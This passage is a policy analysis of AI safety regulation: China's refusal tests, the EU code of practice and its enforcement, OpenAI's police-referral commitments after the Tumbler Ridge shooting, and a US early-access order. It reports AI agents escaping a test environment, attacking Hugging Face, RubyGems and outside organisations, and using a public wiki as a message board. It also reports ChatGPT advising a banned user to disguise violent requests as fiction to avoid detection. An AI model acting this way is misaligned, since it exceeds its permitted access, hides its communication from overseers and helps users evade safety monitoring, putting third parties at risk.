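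*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the draft national standard addresses some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aims to block content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Pan and Xu call the result censorship because the government requires companies to withhold political information. CSET also doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the final standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

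The design of the refusal test supports the critics. The bank of questions that models should refuse must cover incitement to subvert the state and damage to its image, but it need not include any questions about fraud, malware or biological weapons. In 2024, TC260 told companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it did not require a test for this. The national standard omits the general chapter that contained this instruction.

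A single refusal rate counts it as a success both when a model refuses to help promote a terrorist group and when it refuses to help with a peaceful petition. The Chinese government may regard both requests as threats to public order, but only the first refusal reduces harmful use in the sense that matters for judging safety agreements. That refusal may protect people from violence, while refusing to help with the petition protects nobody from injury, fraud or abuse and may stop people from complaining about a real danger. No study cited here measured whether the rules reduced crime or injuries.

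A government could still require a refusal rate for a narrower purpose, such as preventing help with weapons or malware. It would need to set a separate minimum rate for each danger, so that good results on one couldn't hide failures on another. It would also need outside testers who ask questions the company has never seen, then reword them and try again when refused, as a determined criminal would.

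## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has combined compulsory rules, like China's refusal rates, with a voluntary approach, like the pledges made in Washington and Seoul, which carry no penalty. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, gives developers binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to fulfil them.

### Binding duties and a voluntary code

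The duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, which include all the leading language models. Since August 2025, anyone offering such a model in the EU has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models make possible), protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

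Article 55 is short and doesn't explain what counts as a good test or a sufficient safeguard, so the Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code with the details. The Commission published the code's safety and security chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), on 10 July 2025, along with separate chapters on transparency and copyright.

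According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties and must prove in some other way that it meets them. Under the code's opening terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so signing doesn't give a company immunity.

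### From risk assessment to incident report

A signer starts by writing a safety framework, much like those that companies promised in Seoul. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Within five business days, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons.

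Before releasing a model, the company does a full risk assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. Every signer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The company adds any others it finds and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. Ordinary fraud isn't one of the four, a gap the code shares with the companies' own frameworks.

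The company then tests the model and combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents, research and forecasts, to estimate each risk. It compares the estimate with the acceptance levels it has set in its framework, which it usually defines by what a model can do. For each level, the framework must describe the safeguards the company would need and estimate when one of its models will reach the next level.

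If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the beginning. It must not go ahead until it has found the risks acceptable. The code gives refusal training, filters, gradual release and the removal of dangerous training data as examples of safeguards, but each company chooses its own and does not have to reach a particular refusal rate.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

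ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company must send the AI Office a report containing the results before it puts the model on the market. This requirement would have addressed much of the complaint about Google's late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the public gets only a summary of the report, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the company has to keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. Article 55 requires it to report them "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for this, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

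| Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These requirements apply even if the company only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

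The deadline starts only when the company knows of the incident, so a company that hardly monitors its users will discover less misuse and have less to report. The drafters anticipated part of this problem. They noted that relevant records are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so it needs a system for keeping them beforehand.

### Who signed, and what they gain

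The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code very harmful to innovation, and the copyright chapter an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

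Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. If Meta had refused a pledge like the one in Seoul, it would have had no obligations. Because the Act still applies, Meta must meet all of its duties under it and loses only the easiest way to prove that it has done so.

A signer also has some protection if things go wrong, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of

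€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million,

so the percentage applies to every company larger than that. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

The effect of a fine on a developer's decision depends on the chance of being caught. If the developer put the chance of the maximum fine at one in 20, the expected cost would be €30 million, which may be less than it would lose by delaying an important model for a few weeks. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall, which could cost a large developer far more because it could lose its European customers.

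The Commission can also demand information and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses access or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers. The American and British testing institutes have none of these powers.

Before the Commission orders a company to act, it normally holds a formal dialogue in which the company can offer promises. The Commission can then make those promises binding, so a developer could face a fine for breaking a promise it made voluntarily. Signers of the Washington and Seoul commitments have not faced that risk.

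### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

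The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office, which suggests that developers who cooperate with the regulator face fewer formal questions.

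The hardest cases began before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'") that Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests.

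Two further incidents tested the reporting duty. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, which matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

In the second incident, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. Outside researchers revealed the attack on 11 September. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew of the attack and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

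Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signers five days to report them, so a signer probably has less room to dispute whether it must report an incident than a developer that relies on the Act alone. But the developer is still the first to decide whether a breach is serious.

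In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic directly. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It also asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

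By early December the Commission had fined nobody. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both accounts are in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

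The Act's exemption for research could stop these cases, because the Hugging Face and Claude incidents happened during tests inside the companies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code partly supports that view, because its signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a company can be fined only for breaking the Act, so a court that reads the exemption broadly could leave this part of the code without legal force.

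In these incidents, AI agents acted by themselves during the developers' tests, and no customer used a model to hurt somebody. The cases therefore show how the Commission uses its powers, but they provide hardly any evidence on whether the rules reduce fraud, attacks or other harmful use.

### How much of this is new

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the safety chapter with the published frameworks and model documentation of more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the draft's measures. Much of the code therefore describes what the most careful developers had already promised or done.

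The code may still add something. A relevant passage may cover only part of a measure, and a measure that five companies had adopted could still be new to the others. The comparison also predates the final code, so it can't show what anyone changed after signing. To find that out, a researcher would need to compare signers' conduct before and after July 2025 with Meta's, which would be an imperfect comparison because Meta is subject to the same law.

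The difference between EU rules and voluntary practice is easiest to see in what companies must tell the government. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). OpenAI might have told European officials about the Graz incident even without a requirement. But when the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, it could demand more, and companies could be fined for misleading answers.

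The code may also make existing promises harder to abandon. Anthropic dropped its main safety promise in February 2026, but as a signer of the code it still has to hold back a model if it finds the risks unacceptable. It can loosen its criteria for judging those risks, but it must then send the AI Office the new version and explain what it changed and why. A company bound only by its own pledge can rewrite its rules without justifying them to a regulator.

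These are reasons to expect the code to change developers' practices more than the White House pledge did, particularly among developers that had done little before, but they aren't measurements of its effect.

### Who checks the thresholds

Critics who want stricter rules object that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. Two signers could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions, each in line with its own framework. Signers must justify their criteria, and the AI Office can challenge those justifications, but only if it has staff who can judge whether they are sound.

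The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's drafters had recommended 100, along with higher pay and faster recruitment, because the Office competes with AI companies and Britain's AISI for the same experts. Their recommendations appear in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

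The drafters also wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria. Thirty-six people might follow ten developers fairly closely but couldn't examine hundreds of models in any depth.

In November 2026, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament sent EU leaders an open letter about the same weakness. According to Uuk's summary, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as test results and the amount of computing used. The signers also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

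The Commission has responded to doubts about enforcement by stressing its powers. "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September, adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a useful start, but testing two models doesn't show that the AI Office can check the safety claims of every developer it supervises.

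Companies complain about cost and vagueness. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the code's obligations as extensive and says its rules on compliance and audits may conflict with a company's existing procedures. The firm also found that the code leaves important questions open, including when an incident is serious enough to report. This vagueness can worry cautious companies, but it also gives developers some leeway, which can help careless ones.

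The Commission responds to concerns about cost by saying that signing reduces a developer's administrative burden. This is a good reason to sign, since the duties exist anyway, but it doesn't address the objection that the duties themselves are too expensive. The code does allow simpler procedures for smaller companies.

The Commission has mostly addressed vagueness with guidance. Its AI Office chairs a task force that the signers set up to help apply the code consistently, and the Commission has published a template for incident reports. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a checklist. It appeared in October 2026, 15 months after the code and nearly three months after companies could first be fined. For incident reports, where delay can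 leave other people exposed to the same danger, a few published examples of what does and doesn't count as serious would probably help more than another checklist.

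## OpenAI's promises to Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The reporting deadlines in the EU's code start after a serious incident. In February 2026 the Canadian government asked OpenAI to act earlier by calling the police when a ChatGPT user seems likely to attack someone. OpenAI had banned a teenager in British Columbia in June 2025 without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. Canada had no national rules on when an AI company must contact the police, so the promises OpenAI made in response were voluntary.

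### The ban, the second account and the shooting

OpenAI's automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer her. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

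Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

The American magazine *Mother Jones* published the first account of the conversations in September 2026. Its journalist Mark Follman had read large parts of the chat history, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Follman reported that the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and that ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fictional or hypothetical to avoid being flagged again. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but she repeated or reworded her requests until it answered.

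On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

After *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the ban, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's safety team to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Solomon said the ministers were disappointed that OpenAI had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that the ministers threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve how it alerts police. O'Leary sent the letter two days after the meeting.

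### What OpenAI promised

The most important part of the letter is the new criteria for calling the police, which let OpenAI refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date but may still be about to commit violence. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and to work on being open about its reports to the police.

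In the letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police so that warnings would reach them quickly. To catch banned users who return, it would strengthen its detection system, give priority to the most dangerous people, and periodically check the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. ChatGPT would also direct people in distress to helplines in their country or region.

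Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made further promises in a video call with Solomon on 4 March. He agreed to a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. According to Solomon, Altman also agreed that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any it should have referred. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the call, did not specifically confirm this review.

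OpenAI made a weaker promise about Canadian experts, agreeing only to assess how it could include specialists in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviews high-risk cases from Canada. It also promised to write a report on its new systems for finding high-risk and returning users. Solomon planned to give the report to the Canadian AI Safety Institute for advice.

OpenAI agreed to arrange a meeting between Altman and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

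O'Leary's letter helps show which changes the government caused. OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its referral criteria several months earlier, before the shooting, so the ministers did not prompt that change. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was setting up direct police contacts at the ministers' request. Solomon also asked for the review of old cases, so the government probably caused that change too, if OpenAI carried it out.

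The threat of legislation seems to have worked quickly, but its effect may not last. OpenAI had offered nothing substantial, then sent a list of commitments two days later. Eby called the changes "cold comfort" and argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the government on online safety, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves, and argued that regulation should ensure they comply.

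No bill accompanied the promises. In February, Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller, were drafting laws on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether those laws would cover chatbots. In March, the government was still considering measures that included new transparency expectations for AI systems. The promises in O'Leary's letter apply only to OpenAI, though Solomon also planned to meet other AI companies, according to *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026).

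### From a flagged conversation to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a police referral. Automated tools, including filters and models that reason about a conversation, check what people write and how they behave for signs of danger. Trained staff review anything the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.

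When a case suggests serious harm outside ChatGPT, staff investigate it in more detail and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI concludes that the risk to other people is imminent and credible, it notifies the police. The police must then identify the person, decide whether they have grounds to act, and arrive in time.

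Each step can fail. A user may disguise a plan as a story, and the automated tools can't treat every violent story as a warning, because OpenAI wants to let people discuss violence in fiction, history and the news. Staff who read a flagged conversation know what the person typed, but they probably don't know whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a classmate.

Detection worked for Van Rootselaar's first account, and the problem was the threshold for calling the police. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what went wrong with the second account. Follman asked whether the company's systems had ever flagged it, and OpenAI declined to answer any questions about the reporting. OpenAI needs better detection if its systems missed the account, and better review if staff dismissed a flag.

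A ban can make a dangerous person harder to monitor. The user loses access only until they open another account, and unless OpenAI recognises the new account, its staff can't read the new conversations alongside the earlier ones. A ban may be enough for someone who only wanted help with a fraudulent letter, but without a referral it doesn't reduce the danger from someone who may be planning to kill people.

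Warnings can also get delayed on the way to the police. In one Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The promise of a direct contact at the RCMP is modest but useful because it removes steps like these in Canada.

### Finding 100 attackers among a billion users

As with the nuclear filter, most flags will be false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and an automated screen catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. The screen would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people.

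The chance that a flagged person is planning an attack is

*P* = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of users who are planning an attack, *t* the share of planners the screen catches, and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags. With *p* = 0.0000001, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.0001, the answer is about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. This is the base-rate problem. The screen is right about 99.99% of innocent users, but there are ten million innocent users for every planner.

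Catching the last ten planners would hardly change the odds that a flag is correct. To make one flag in ten correct, the developer would have to cut false flags from 100,000 to about 800, wrongly flagging fewer than one user in a million.

Human reviewers therefore have to discard nearly 100,000 flags while keeping the 90 that identify planners. The table compares two hypothetical approaches. Lenient reviewers refer 80% of the planners they see and 1% of the innocent people, while strict reviewers refer 50% and 0.1%.

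| | Planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Referred by lenient reviewers | 72 | about 1,000 |
| Referred by strict reviewers | 45 | about 100 |

About one in 15 of the lenient reviewers' referrals is correct, compared with nearly one in three of the strict reviewers', but the strict reviewers miss 27 more planners. Switching from strict to lenient review would refer about 900 more innocent people to the police, or about 33 for each additional planner found. OpenAI made roughly this change when it stopped requiring signs of a target, means and timing for a referral.

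Whether 33 is too many depends largely on what the police do. Many people would accept 33 polite doorstep conversations for a chance to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 33 armed raids.

The amount of work is manageable. If the 100,090 flags arrive over a year and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 21 full-time staff. If that many arrived every week, the company would need more than 1,000. Judging intent from text is harder, which is also why the comparison with other kinds of reporting can mislead. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. An image of abuse can be illegal whatever its owner intends to do next. A program can also match it against known images, but there is no equivalent list of sentences for identifying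 people who will commit murder.

Even a correct referral may come to nothing. Say that the police receive 90% of the lenient reviewers' correct warnings in time, and manage to stop the attack in half of those cases. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.324,

so the whole system prevents about 32 of the 100 attacks. A perfect screen would raise that only to 36. Better work by the police could raise it much more, but OpenAI's promises to Canada affect that only indirectly, by giving them an earlier and clearer warning.

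### Privacy and people who need help

In the example, staff read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who weren't planning anything. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can access and requires them to keep what they read confidential, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks that requiring AI developers to report people to the police at a lower threshold could harm privacy. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to let Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that a chatbot is not much different. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagreed, arguing that developers design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive, which can be deadly in the wrong hands.

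Mac is right that ChatGPT differs from an email service because it answers users' messages, and if Follman's report is accurate, some of its answers made things worse. But this is mainly a reason to hold OpenAI responsible for the answers. It doesn't make users' messages less private or false alarms less common. Geist's comparison is also limited, because OpenAI already scans conversations and reports some users voluntarily. A law would probably change how often that happens and who sets the threshold for reporting.

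Much of the harm from false alarms is likely to fall on people in a mental health crisis. According to OpenAI figures reported by Platformer, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week, and 0.15%, or 1.2 million, expressed suicidal intent. If 1% of the suicidal users also wrote something that triggered a screen for violence, they alone would produce 12,000 flags a week.

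OpenAI has tried to separate users who may harm others from users who may harm themselves. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In practice the groups overlap. According to Follman, Van Rootselaar had uploaded images of both self-harm and deadly violence to others.

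Looser referral criteria may also stop people from asking for help. Someone frightened by unwanted thoughts of hurting a relative might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor. If they expect a police visit, they may tell neither. A count of false referrals would not include these people, because they never wrote the message.

The Brazilian case shows how much can depend on one referral. Rijo reports that police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

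The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it isn't, an innocent man lost nearly two months of his life. The lawyer's complaint is a good one either way, because a plan and role-play can look the same when half the conversation is missing. A developer that refers someone to the police should send enough of both sides of the conversation for them to tell the difference.

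### Over 200 referrals and new limits on violent content

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As support, it linked to news reports on two cases, the one in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida.

As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not give the number of referrals for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether any of the 200 referrals went to the RCMP, or whether any came from the old cases that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to review. With 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every four million users.

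OpenAI also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever their reason for asking. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. When a user seems fixated on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the conversation, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if nothing suggests they intend harm.

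These limits fit the reported facts of the Tumbler Ridge case fairly well. According to *Mother Jones*, the shooter's last exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, were about when school shootings happen and the timing of earlier ones. But OpenAI concedes that some of the detail it will withhold is available elsewhere online, and the limits will also inconvenience historians, journalists and people who work on school safety. If OpenAI ends a conversation and the person moves to another company's chatbot, OpenAI can't see what they ask there.

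Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it closes their child's account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the child's. A mistaken alert to a parent does much less damage than a mistaken report to the police.

The Canadian government has made some progress on checking the company. Solomon said in April that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. That access should let the institute judge whether the referral criteria are sensible. It would also need a sample of real cases, including ones that reviewers dismissed, to check whether staff apply the criteria properly.

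### What the courts have and have not decided

OpenAI has acknowledged that it flagged, reviewed and banned the first account, did not tell the police, and found the second account only after the shooting. Other claims about the accounts come from journalists' sources or from people suing the company.

British Columbia announced in September 2026 that it had sued OpenAI in California for negligence, as survivors and victims' families had already done. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court had tested that allegation when the province announced its suit, though *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the survivors' and families' claims,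 arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools.

The lawsuit also claims that a single telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, since the police would have had eight months to act. But nobody has established what they would have done with a report about violent conversations that named no date or target, and several other local institutions on OpenAI's list might also have intervened.

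On 3 December Judge Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December. Passages with practical guidance on explosives or other weapons will stay sealed for now. To keep the conversations sealed, OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law on stored communications, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge found these reasons insufficient, partly because neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy. The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

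OpenAI is also in a dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who asked for its policies and for details of its products' interactions with the shooter, which the company did not provide. In June the commissioner opened an investigation, and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The investigation concerns how OpenAI used personal information and whether ChatGPT's answers were appropriate, including whether they could have influenced the shooter's behaviour.

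Challenging the order doesn't break OpenAI's promises to Ottawa, because the company offered to work on openness about its police referrals but did not offer to hand over an individual user's conversations. It also faces dozens of lawsuits, which give it a reason to be careful about what it hands over. Still, the shooter's conversations are the best available evidence of how OpenAI's safeguards failed, and ten months after the shooting, Canadians had learned about those conversations mostly from a magazine.

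### What would show that referrals prevent violence

The number of referrals, like the number of closed accounts, can rise without any increase in danger, for example because OpenAI has loosened its criteria or started working through old cases. In the invented example, lenient reviewers made 1,072 referrals and strict ones made 145, although the number of planned attacks was the same. If OpenAI's 200 referrals were as accurate as the lenient reviewers', about 13 of the people referred were planning an attack. If they were as accurate as the strict reviewers', about 62 were. Some of those people would have given up anyway, and the police may already have known about others.

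OpenAI could publish more than the total number of referrals to police. Its report on government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 gives the number of requests of each type, how many led OpenAI to disclose data, and how many accounts were affected. A similar table for referrals could show how many went to each country, how long after the first flag each was made, and what the police found. The most useful categories of findings would be a weapon and a plan, a person who needed medical help, and a false alarm. The police would have to report their findings to OpenAI, which its direct contact with the RCMP should make easier.

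Missed cases matter just as much. After every serious attack, investigators could ask each large developer whether the attacker had an account, whether its systems had flagged the account, and what staff did next. The answers would provide an estimate of how many attackers the system misses, which counting referrals would not reveal.

The review of old cases could be especially informative because it would identify people who meet the new criteria but whom OpenAI did not refer at the time. Their later conduct would give some idea of what happens without a referral. Suppose OpenAI found 300 such people, and the police established that three of them had gone on to commit serious violence. That is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.9%. If the people in OpenAI's 200 recent referrals were equally dangerous, between about one and six of them would have committed serious violence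 without a referral, so the referrals could have prevented at most about six attacks.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, covering July to December 2026, is due in early 2027. The reports are supposed to address how well the safeguards work, but OpenAI has not committed to including any particular figures. The Canadian government could still ask for some, starting with how many old cases OpenAI reviewed and how many it passed to the RCMP.

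## Early access, a forced withdrawal and a voluntary accord in the United States in 2026

Canadian ministers had to threaten OpenAI with a law they had not yet written, but American officials could use an existing one. They did so against Anthropic in June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for early access to new models. All the developers that made promises to the administration later that year had seen the government act against Anthropic.

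### Early access for up to 30 days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House drafted an order in response and invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

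Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would respond hastily to the next dangerous model and probably go too far. Anthropic's models were withdrawn 17 days after this warning was published.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the decision about which models count as "covered frontier models" to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA decides using classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps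 to choose. Banks, hospitals or power companies might be among these partners, and could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals use it to attack them.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, before the public does. There is no set length for the partners' exclusive access, although they would do most of the repairs during that time.

The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, at least under its section on early access.

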